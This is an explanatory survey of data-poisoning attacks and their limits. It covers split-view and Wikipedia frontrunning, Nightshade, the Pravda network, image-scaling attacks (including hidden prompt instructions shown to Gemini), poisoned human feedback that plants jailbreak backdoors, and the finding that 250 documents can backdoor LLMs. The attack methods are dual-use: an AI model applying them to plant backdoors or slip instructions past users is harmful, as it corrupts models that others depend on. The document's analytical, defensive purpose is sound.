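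The researchers chose ten stereotypes about African Americans and had ChatGPT-4o write prompts in AAVE, each with a toxic reply that fitted one of the stereotypes. They mixed these pairs into Dolly-15k, a public set of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned two small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts in AAVE and the same prompts in Standard American English (SAE), and scored the replies with Detoxify, an automatic classifier that gives more toxic text a higher score.

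| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B, AAVE | 1B, SAE | 3B, AAVE | 3B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 (0.1%) | about 4,000 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 40 (1%) | about 4,000 | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| 200 (5%) | about 4,000 | 23.84 | 11.5 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 50 (0.33%) | 15,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 (0.66%) | 15,000 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
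| 200 (1.31%) | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

At a 5% poisoning rate, both models became far more toxic in reply to AAVE than to SAE. The smaller model's SAE score also rose, from 0.30 to 11.5. This is substantial collateral damage, although Abbas and colleagues describe SAE as largely unaffected.

Abbas and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but their results don't support this. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones, the smaller model scored 66.1 on AAVE and the larger one 2.43. The larger model was also less toxic with 4 or 40 poisoned examples than with none. They suggest that model scale and the trigger interact in complex ways. But they report only one score per condition and no error bars, so much of this variation could be noise, and the evidence for an effect at very low poisoning rates is weak.

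Detoxify can miss a stereotype in polite language, so GPT-4o also rated the replies for bias from 1 to 5 and checked them for the ten stereotypes. At 5% poison, it found stereotypes in 72% of the larger Llama model's replies and gave an average bias score of 3.6. For a third model, Qwen 2.5, it found them in 34% of replies after 4 poisoned examples and 38% after 200 in the larger dataset. The Qwen results include no unpoisoned comparison, so the poison may have contributed little to either figure. GPT-4o also saw the AAVE prompt alongside each reply, which could have influenced its rating.

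The poisoned Llama models produced racial slurs that weren't in the poisoned data, while the clean models refused the same requests. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to weakened safeguards, but they also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safeguards too. The study covers one dialect and a few small models, and tests no real application.

### Telling an attack from ordinary bias

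Before any poisoning, the larger Llama model scored 5.30 on AAVE and 0.80 on SAE. Unpoisoned data can produce such gaps because it records past discrimination, or because annotators make more mistakes about some people than others. It is therefore impossible to tell from a gap alone whether someone caused it deliberately.

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, show that an attack can closely resemble ordinary error. They took 26,684 chest X-rays, changed some positive labels to "no finding" for patients of one sex or age group, and trained a model on the collection to detect pneumonia. The model missed more pneumonia in that group, and the bias mostly carried over to two other X-ray collections. An auditor could look for this bias by breaking the results down by group. Kulkarni and colleagues call such attacks undetectable, but this applies to someone who checks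 only overall performance.

The auditor would need labels from independent doctors to do this, because the attack also changed the validation labels, and a model that misses pneumonia in children looks accurate when tested against labels that miss it too. The doctors could then reread a sample of the group's training images. If the wrong labels came mostly from one account, or all appeared in the same week, that would suggest tampering. Errors spread over many hospitals and years would look more like ordinary bias. Retraining without the suspect records would help show whether they caused the gap.

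None of this shows whether the errors were deliberate, because an attacker with many accounts can spread them out and a single careless radiologist can concentrate them. If the radiologist and the attacker change the same labels, they produce the same dataset, so the auditor has to look for evidence outside it, such as access logs or payments.

An audit will often miss the harmed group. Many medical datasets lack demographic information, and a group found by ClusterMatch may have no name, so auditors may not think to check it. Small groups may also have too few test cases for a reliable result, which is why Kulkarni and colleagues left patients over 80 out of their main results. Rereading labels won't reveal the attack if the labels are correct. Solans and colleagues describe a developer who deliberately selects training records to bias a tool against one group. Every record could be genuine,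 and the auditor would have to find out which ones the developer left out.

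## Poison at collection: datasets gathered from the web

Most of the experiments so far began with the attacker's samples already in the training set. Image generators and language models learn largely from the open web, where anyone can publish, but an attacker who publishes a poisoned page can't be sure that anyone will collect it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two weaknesses that remove most of that uncertainty. Some datasets consist of links to content that can change after the maintainer has checked it. Others are snapshots of editable sites, which can copy a page before anyone has checked the latest edit.

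### Links that change hands

LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, is a list of five billion web addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies could breach copyright or privacy. So each team that wants the dataset downloads the images from their original websites, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then some of the websites' domain names have expired because their owners stopped renewing them. Someone else can register an expired name and decide what the old addresses deliver, while the captions stay the same. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address.

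The researchers examined ten datasets in 2022. The table gives the share of images on expired domains and the minimum share that $1,000 would have bought. The last column covers integrity hashes, the main defence.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Integrity hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | already had them |
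| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | already had them |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | none |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | added after disclosure |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | added after disclosure |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | added after disclosure |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | none |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | added after disclosure |
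| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | added after disclosure |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | added after disclosure |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled 0.1% of it on the day it was released.

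Buying expired domains can poison a dataset only for people who download it afterward. To measure how many people still do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error to every image request, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks by searching for domains that had changed both owner and images. In CC-3M they found one, and its new owner was serving advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but they checked only a few thousand of its 5.6 million domains.

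To test whether control over images alone, without the captions, would be enough to change a model, the researchers trained a model that matches images to text on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced some of the images that an attacker could have bought. They used each of ten unrelated pictures to replace 1,000 images whose captions contained a chosen word, such as "apple". The model then gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label that the researchers wanted. They also tried to make a safety filter reject ten other pictures as unsafe, and succeeded with nine. Each target needed only 0.00025% of the dataset. The success rates are rough because they come from a single training run with twenty targets.

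### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

Wikipedia asks people not to crawl its live site and publishes regular snapshots of its articles instead. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if an article is copied during those minutes, the snapshot permanently contains the vandalised version. When Carlini and colleagues studied the snapshots, articles were copied in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider could usually estimate to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. They use the term *frontrunning* for an attack that times a malicious edit to land just before then.

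The researchers made no edits. They estimated from the timing of past snapshots and 18 months of edit history that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Reaching that figure would require a malicious edit to every article, and they concede that rate limits and bans would get in the way. The figure is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit to a typical article ends up in the snapshot. The median across languages was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%, partly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots. Multilingual models also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

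Wikipedia could copy articles into its snapshots in random order. Spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them, since editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and include the corrections that trusted editors make during that day. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure would stop a change that looks legitimate to editors. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't say whether the snapshots changed.

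### Integrity hashes and their cost

A more complete fix for link lists is for the maintainer to publish a *cryptographic hash* of each image along with its link. The hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The downloader recomputes each hash and discards any image whose hash doesn't match the published one.

After the disclosure, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets published hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to img2dataset, which had made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But hashes only help if people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, and nearly all the download scripts in circulation didn't check them. Three more datasets came out without hashes after the paper first appeared.

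Maintainers have a reason to hesitate over strict hash checks. Websites constantly resize, crop and re-encode their pictures, and the changed images fail the check just as poisoned ones do. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would therefore have discarded 62% of the available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to a preference for accurate models over secure ones. *Perceptual hashes*, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass them.

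The conference reviewers accepted the paper but complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it exposes no fundamental flaw. The researchers replied that large datasets almost never have those checks. Both points are fair, since the weakness was easy to fix but widespread.

### Nightshade and Poison Fountain

Checking a hash doesn't help if the image was already poisoned when the maintainer found it, and some artists now publish such images on purpose. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that alters an artist's pictures before they go online, to damage the image generators of companies that scrape them without permission.

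Nightshade exploits the fact that datasets have relatively few examples of most concepts. LAION-Aesthetic contains 600 million captioned images, but over 92% of the nouns in its captions each appear with less than 0.04% of the images. As with the beekeepers, the attacker only has to outweigh the examples of one concept. Nightshade uses feature collision to make many accurately captioned pictures of dogs resemble cats to the generator, rather than targeting one photograph. A model that trains on enough of these pictures draws cats when someone asks for dogs.

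The researchers trained one model from scratch on a million images and updated three existing models with 100,000 images each. The attack succeeded 70–80% of the time with 50 poisoned images and over 84% of the time with 200. The damage also spread to related words, such as "puppy" and "husky", and mostly survived further training. One model trained on 500 poisoned images still failed 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean images.

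These numbers should be compared with the size of the updates, which were much smaller than the hundreds of millions of images behind the existing models. A word that appears in 0.04% of captions would turn up about 40 times in 100,000 captions, so 100 poisoned images would outnumber the clean ones with that word. In the model trained from scratch, the attack needed poison equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. The existing models were originally trained on an average of 986,000 related images per concept. If the 2% held at that scale, an attacker would need nearly 20,000 poisoned images per concept to corrupt such a model during its original training.

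A popular tool might produce that many, and people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. But the download count doesn't show how many altered images people posted, or whether those images targeted the same concepts. Shan and colleagues demonstrate the effect only on models they trained or updated themselves, and don't show that an altered image entered a company's training set.

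None of the filters Shan's team tested stopped Nightshade, but a later one did much better. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built a tool that learns from public examples what the alterations look like. The University of Cambridge reports that it detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it works because the alterations have a regular structure that a network can reconstruct and subtract. Shan's team had argued that detection would still serve artists, because companies would leave the flagged images out. That argument fails if companies can clean the images instead. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, removed six other kinds of image protection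 with general-purpose models.

Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, recruits website owners instead of artists. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), the owners add links to pages of deliberately false or harmful material, which AI companies' crawlers then collect. An anonymous employee of a large US technology company told the news site The Register about the project, in a passage quoted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. The project was inspired by research from the AI company Anthropic on how few malicious documents can affect a model. Commenters in Hacker News' *Poison Fountain* thread disagreed about whether the aim was to make companies pay for data or to hold back AI altogether.

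Red Hot Cyber writes that the material ends up in training sets, but this describes what the plan is meant to do. None of these accounts identifies a dataset that contains the material or a model that it changed. Companies can also block pages they know about or filter the text after collecting it.

### The Pravda network: training or retrieval?

The Pravda network operates on a much larger scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suspected that the sites were aimed more at chatbots than at people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".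 Its researchers were cautious about motive, writing of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder, it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's own phrase, "retrieved data", which is different from training data. Many chatbots search the web when they receive a question and add the pages they find to the model's input. Planting a false page for them to find is inference-time manipulation,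 and its influence ends if the page disappears from the search results.

Poisoning a model's training data is often confused with planting a false page that a chatbot looks up when it answers. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who invented a ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists, put himself first, and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. The chatbots almost certainly looked the page up, because a day is hardly long enough to collect it, train a model on it and release the result.

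Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots with 13 prompts about the network's claims. They repeated each prompt from two cities and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified. Nearly all these citations came from Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and failing to separate claims that chatbots repeated from claims that they flagged as false. Their own sample is also small, since the 416 answers came from only 13 prompts and are not independent.

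The citations appeared almost entirely in answers to very specific prompts on subjects that reliable outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to a "data void", a shortage of good sources, rather than manipulation. But the two explanations are compatible. Nightshade works because each concept has few clean examples, and a propagandist would also expect the most success where there are few competing sources. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but doubt that this one does, because the network republishes content indiscriminately.

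The network has millions of articles on the open web, so it is very likely that at least one AI company's crawler has collected some. Riddle also reports that Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign interference online, found links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles. But neither study of chatbots shows that the articles passed a company's filters or changed a model's parameters. A better test would run the chatbot with web search off and, ideally, compare its model with one trained without the articles.

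### Official guidance on provenance

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued *AI Data Security* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. The guidance treats the origin of data as a security matter. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), one of the partners, lists three main concerns: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift (change in the data over time). The guidance discusses split-view poisoning by name, according to CPO Magazine, and recommends credentials that record where content came from, digitally signed databases, and formal certification from companies that supply models. The magazine describes some of this as practical for small, specialised systems but much harder with the volume of data a large language model needs. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, similarly warns against one set of rules for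 all AI data and suggests applying existing cybersecurity practices to each component.

Signatures and credentials can establish who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the content is safe to learn from. An artist could attach genuine credentials to a Nightshade image, and a Pravda site could sign every article. Someone still has to decide which publishers to trust, and Carlini and colleagues consider any such choice ad hoc for the web as a whole. They suggest that a downloader could accept an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, though the Pravda network already publishes the same material on about 150 sites.

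## Poison at preprocessing and labelling: images that change when resized

An image can have a valid signature and match its published hash but still mislead everyone who inspects it, because models usually train on a resized copy. Most image classifiers accept only one input size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so software shrinks each picture first. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that all nine popular networks they examined used a fixed input size. They also made pictures that show a sheep at full size and a wolf after shrinking.

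### Reading every tenth pixel

Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method of resizing an image, shrinks a row of 100 pixels to 10 by copying every tenth pixel and ignoring the other 90. If the row is white and an attacker paints those ten pixels black, it is 90% white before shrinking and entirely black afterwards. In a 100-by-100 image reduced to 10 by 10, the method copies 100 of the 10,000 pixels, so the attacker only has to change 1% of the image. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), an early description of the attack, uses a 4-by-4 image reduced to 2 by 2, where a quarter of the pixels determine the result.

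Other methods blend several neighbouring pixels into each new one. The blending window, or kernel, is usually two pixels wide for bilinear scaling and four for bicubic scaling. If the kernel is $\sigma$ pixels wide and each side of the image shrinks by a factor of $\beta$, the share $r$ of pixels that affect the result is limited by

$$r\le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derived this bound and looked up the kernel widths in the source code of three widely used image libraries. With those widths, the bound gives these maximum shares for an image that shrinks tenfold on each side:

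| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Bilinear | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| Bicubic | 16% | 16% | 100% |
| Lanczos | 64% | not offered | 100% |
| Area | 100% | 100% | 100% |

OpenCV and TensorFlow used the same kernel width whatever the size of the original, except in area scaling. Pillow widened the kernel for larger originals in every method except nearest neighbour. Area scaling averages all the pixels in a block with equal weight, so the row in the example becomes ten light-grey pixels instead of ten black ones. The attacker could get ten black pixels only by painting the whole row black, which anyone could see.

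The attacker wants the smallest change $\Delta$ to an original image $S$ that makes it shrink to a chosen picture $T$, within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert \mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Making an image that changes when resized doesn't involve a model, so it is far easier than the two-level problem of choosing poison. The attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the output size. Xiao's team inferred both for four commercial image-recognition services using 150 test images, then hid a picture of a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. Three of the services classified every photograph as a sheep or goat. The fourth, Microsoft Azure, tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with over 0.9 confidence. The team attacked the services at inference time, but a poisoner could guess a victim's settings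 the same way.

Quiring's group made a trained network give the attacker's answer for nearly every image, whichever library shrank it. They also showed attack images to 36 people. When each side of the original was more than five times as long as in the shrunken image, most participants noticed nothing odd about the images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow. Participants always spotted the hidden picture in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the attacker had to change so many pixels. A redesigned attack on Pillow that changed fewer pixels fooled the network in only one of 240 cases, and the hidden picture was visible in that case too.

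### Hiding triggers and overlays

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used scaling to hide two kinds of poison. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 256 by 256 pixels so that the victim's software would shrink them eightfold. In the backdoor test, they added a black square to the corner of some training images and changed the labels. With 5% of the images poisoned, the trigger worked almost every time, and hiding the square from reviewers didn't reduce the attack's success rate. An attacker could hide the trigger during training and later stick a visible one on a road sign.

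However, a reviewer may miss the square but could still notice a frog labelled "truck". *Decamouflage* (2020) describes a way around this in face recognition. The attacker hides a picture containing the trigger inside a photograph of the system's administrator and labels the photograph "administrator". The reviewer sees the right face with the right name, while the model learns to connect the trigger with the administrator.

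The other test used clean-label poison. As in the experiments by Shafahi's team, the attacker laid a faint copy of the target photograph over images from another class. The scaling attack reduced this overlay to imperceptible noise at full size and lowered the success rate only slightly. This addresses one complaint about feature collision, that supposedly clean images look damaged. The black square was harder to hide, and a careful reviewer could still find unusual noise in the corner where it was placed.

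These results come from a small network, and the backdoor needed 2,000 poisoned images out of 40,000 to work almost perfectly. The attack also depends on the victim shrinking the images exactly as the attacker expects. Xiao and colleagues note that cropping or filtering an image before shrinking it usually disrupts the effect, though an attacker who knows the details can sometimes compensate. Teams using a public dataset may choose different input sizes, so the poison would probably work against only some of them. Xiao's team had no evidence that anyone had hidden images in public training sets. In a TU Braunschweig announcement (2020), Rieck said that nobody had yet reported a real attack of this kind.

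### Defences, and what current software does

Area scaling withstood every attack Quiring's group designed against it. The attacker could still force the network's answer, but only by overwriting the original image so heavily that the tampering was obvious. Area scaling is slower than the vulnerable methods and can blur details. The group also proposed replacing each pixel that the scaling method reads with the median of its neighbours. This restored the network's original answer for at least 99.6% of attack images and made almost no difference to ordinary ones.

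These tests used a network that had already been trained. Area scaling leaves faint traces of the attack. Traces too weak to fool a trained network might still affect what a new network learns if they appear in the same corner of 2,000 training images. The study didn't test this.

Preventing the attack also doesn't show a dataset's maintainers that someone has tampered with their images. In the 2020 poisoning experiments, comparing brightness levels before and after scaling caught 94.5% of the clean-label images while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. It couldn't reliably find the backdoor images, and an attacker who knew about the test could get many more clean-label images past it.

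Later detectors did better. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) describes a test that breaks an image down into waves of different frequencies. The altered pixels lie at regular intervals, so they produce peaks at predictable places. The researchers' methods caught 99–100% of images in which the whole picture changed. For small triggers, the frequency test caught 90%, and methods that examine the pixels directly caught at least three-quarters. The frequency test failed against attackers who adapted to it, but the pixel methods still worked, so the researchers recommend using both.

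Even a 90% detection rate may not be enough. It would leave about 200 of the 2,000 poisoned images in the earlier experiment, or 0.5% of the training set. That might be too few for a backdoor triggered by a plain black square, but other backdoor attacks have succeeded with 0.1% of the training set poisoned.

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) calls these attacks easy to detect and defeat, and says only some popular platforms' preprocessing methods were vulnerable by default. But in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021), Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz found most scaling defences ineffective when an attacker targeted the scaling step and the model together. Their attack works at inference time and doesn't poison training data.

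Some libraries have since changed their defaults. According to their documentation, PyTorch's image tools have used antialiasing by default since version 0.17, which makes shrinking use more of the original pixels. Antialiasing applies only to bilinear and bicubic scaling, so nearest-neighbour scaling still ignores most of the image. Developers can also turn it off for images stored as tensors, PyTorch's numerical arrays.

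The weakness was still present in products in use in August 2025. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images with hidden instructions that became visible only when the software shrank the images. The security company demonstrated this on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface, and on Genspark, another company's AI service. A training pipeline that shrinks images in the same way would have the same flaw, although these attacks changed no model parameters. Trail of Bits recommends not shrinking images, or showing users what the model receives. A team reviewing training data could similarly inspect the images after resizing.

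### False labels and false preferences

An attacker who controls the labels, including captions, can shift a decision boundary without altering the images. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 attack by Zhong and others in which the trigger is a mismatch between an image and its text, such as the wrong colour in a description, so there is no odd patch of pixels for a defender to look for.

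Language models also learn from preferences. Annotators compare two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual loss for one comparison is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

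where $y^+$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected. A false preference swaps the two, so training raises the score of the worse answer.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and then prefers the harmful answer. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Corrupting the language model itself was harder. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to poison about 5% of the data for the backdoor to survive both stages of training.

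In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, an attacker would need 500 false preferences to damage the reward model and about 5,000, or 5%, to put the backdoor into the language model. If annotators share the work equally, one of 20 would supply 5,000 comparisons and one of 1,000 would supply 100. Many developers would consider 5% a comfortable margin with independent human annotators, but it offers much less protection if a single model does all the labelling, because an attacker who corrupts that model can affect every label.

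Poison can also spread through *synthetic data*, the text, images or labels that one model produces for another to learn from. Esfandiari and colleagues warn that signing and authenticating models probably won't stop poison from passing from one model to another trained on its answers.

How easily the poison spreads probably depends on the attack. Suppose the filter that learned to treat a supplier's name as a sign of spam is now used to label mail for a new filter. It will mislabel every ordinary message from that supplier, and the new filter can learn the same mistake. A backdoor may spread less easily, because if no message in the new dataset contains the trigger, the new filter has no direct example to copy.

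### What cleaning removes and what it misses

Before training, many teams remove repeated samples (*deduplication*) and discard those that seem broken, irrelevant or badly written (*quality filtering*). Deduplication works well against an attacker who relies on repetition. It would reduce the repeated points in the SVM attack by Koh's team to two samples, and an article copied across 150 Pravda sites to one. But the attacker can vary each copy slightly. A looser definition of "duplicate" catches more of these altered copies, but it also removes more legitimate samples that are similar to each other.

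Deduplication can also expose contradictory labels. If the same loan record appears once as "repaid" and once as "defaulted", the software can flag the pair, but someone still has to find out which label is true.

Quality filters catch garbled text and corrupted images but are much less useful against poison that looks like good data, such as a fluent false article or an accurate photograph with a believable but wrong label. In a false preference, both answers may be well written and only the annotator's choice wrong. Asking other people to repeat some comparisons would help, although honest annotators also disagree.

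The order of the steps also matters, because a filter that checks full-size images is given the same harmless picture that a human reviewer sees. Quiring and Rieck note that defences aimed at the poison itself would have to run after the images are shrunk.

It is hard to estimate how much poison would survive all of these steps together. Koh's team tested five filters separately, and Quiring and Rieck tested only detectors for scaling attacks. Neither group ran poisoned data through deduplication, quality filtering and resizing in sequence, then trained a model on what was left. Multiplying the separate detection rates would be misleading, because poison designed to pass one filter may well pass the next.

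## Poison in pretraining data: 250 documents in a language model

An attacker may need to get only a few hundred documents past data cleaning to plant at least one kind of backdoor. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents could plant the same backdoor in both small and fairly large language models. Their study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), concerns *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text.

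The team trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team trained a model three times for every combination.

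A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random. A model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. To test for the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that a language model gives to each token, so gibberish scores higher than predictable prose. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

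With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents the attack failed.

### A fixed count and a shrinking share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. In the largest dataset, their share was

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%$$

The table gives the same calculation for each model at 20 tokens per parameter. The last column shows how many documents of this length would fill 0.1% of the dataset, the share assumed in earlier work.

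| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Models of all sizes learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would have required about 22 times as many as the smallest. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which might have hidden some dilution by their extra clean text. But results were also similar when models of the same size were trained on half or twice the usual amount of clean text.

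Souly's team then tried a different backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from a copy saved halfway through, adding poisoned samples in which the text switched from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor had similar success rates in models that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples, whatever the share.

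Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the number of poisoned samples needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to answer in German after a trigger. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

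The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, with $n$ for the size of the dataset and $\beta$ for the number of poisoned samples:

$$\text{success rate}\approx\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Under this formula, increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from about 32 to 37. Both numbers are below the 50 to 90 that the team observed, and the team warns that many other formulas could fit. The formula is therefore only a rough description of how weakly the count depends on $n$.

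The number of poisoned samples an attack needs stays nearly constant for a given backdoor and training method but can change a lot when either changes, so 250 is not a universal threshold. In GPT-3.5, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a sixteenth of its original value.

### Why more clean text might not help

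A likely explanation is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger. The lender's attacker had to outnumber only the honest records of beekeepers, and here the attacker has almost none to outnumber. If the trigger appears nowhere else, the 250 documents are the only evidence about what follows it, however large the dataset is. Clean text can still weaken the backdoor indirectly, because every update changes parameters that the backdoor also uses.

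The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. A direct test would be to add clean documents that contain the trigger and check whether the attacker then needs more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues didn't run this test.

If the explanation is right, share should matter more for an attack without a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a chosen share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity $\Delta$ roughly followed

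$$\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ changed with the model's size and how long it had trained. They tested no backdoors and used larger shares than most backdoor studies, so this isn't a direct comparison. Still, it suggests that 250 documents would do very little to a model's general quality. Any false text that Poison Fountain spreads about ordinary subjects would have to compete with all the accurate text about them.

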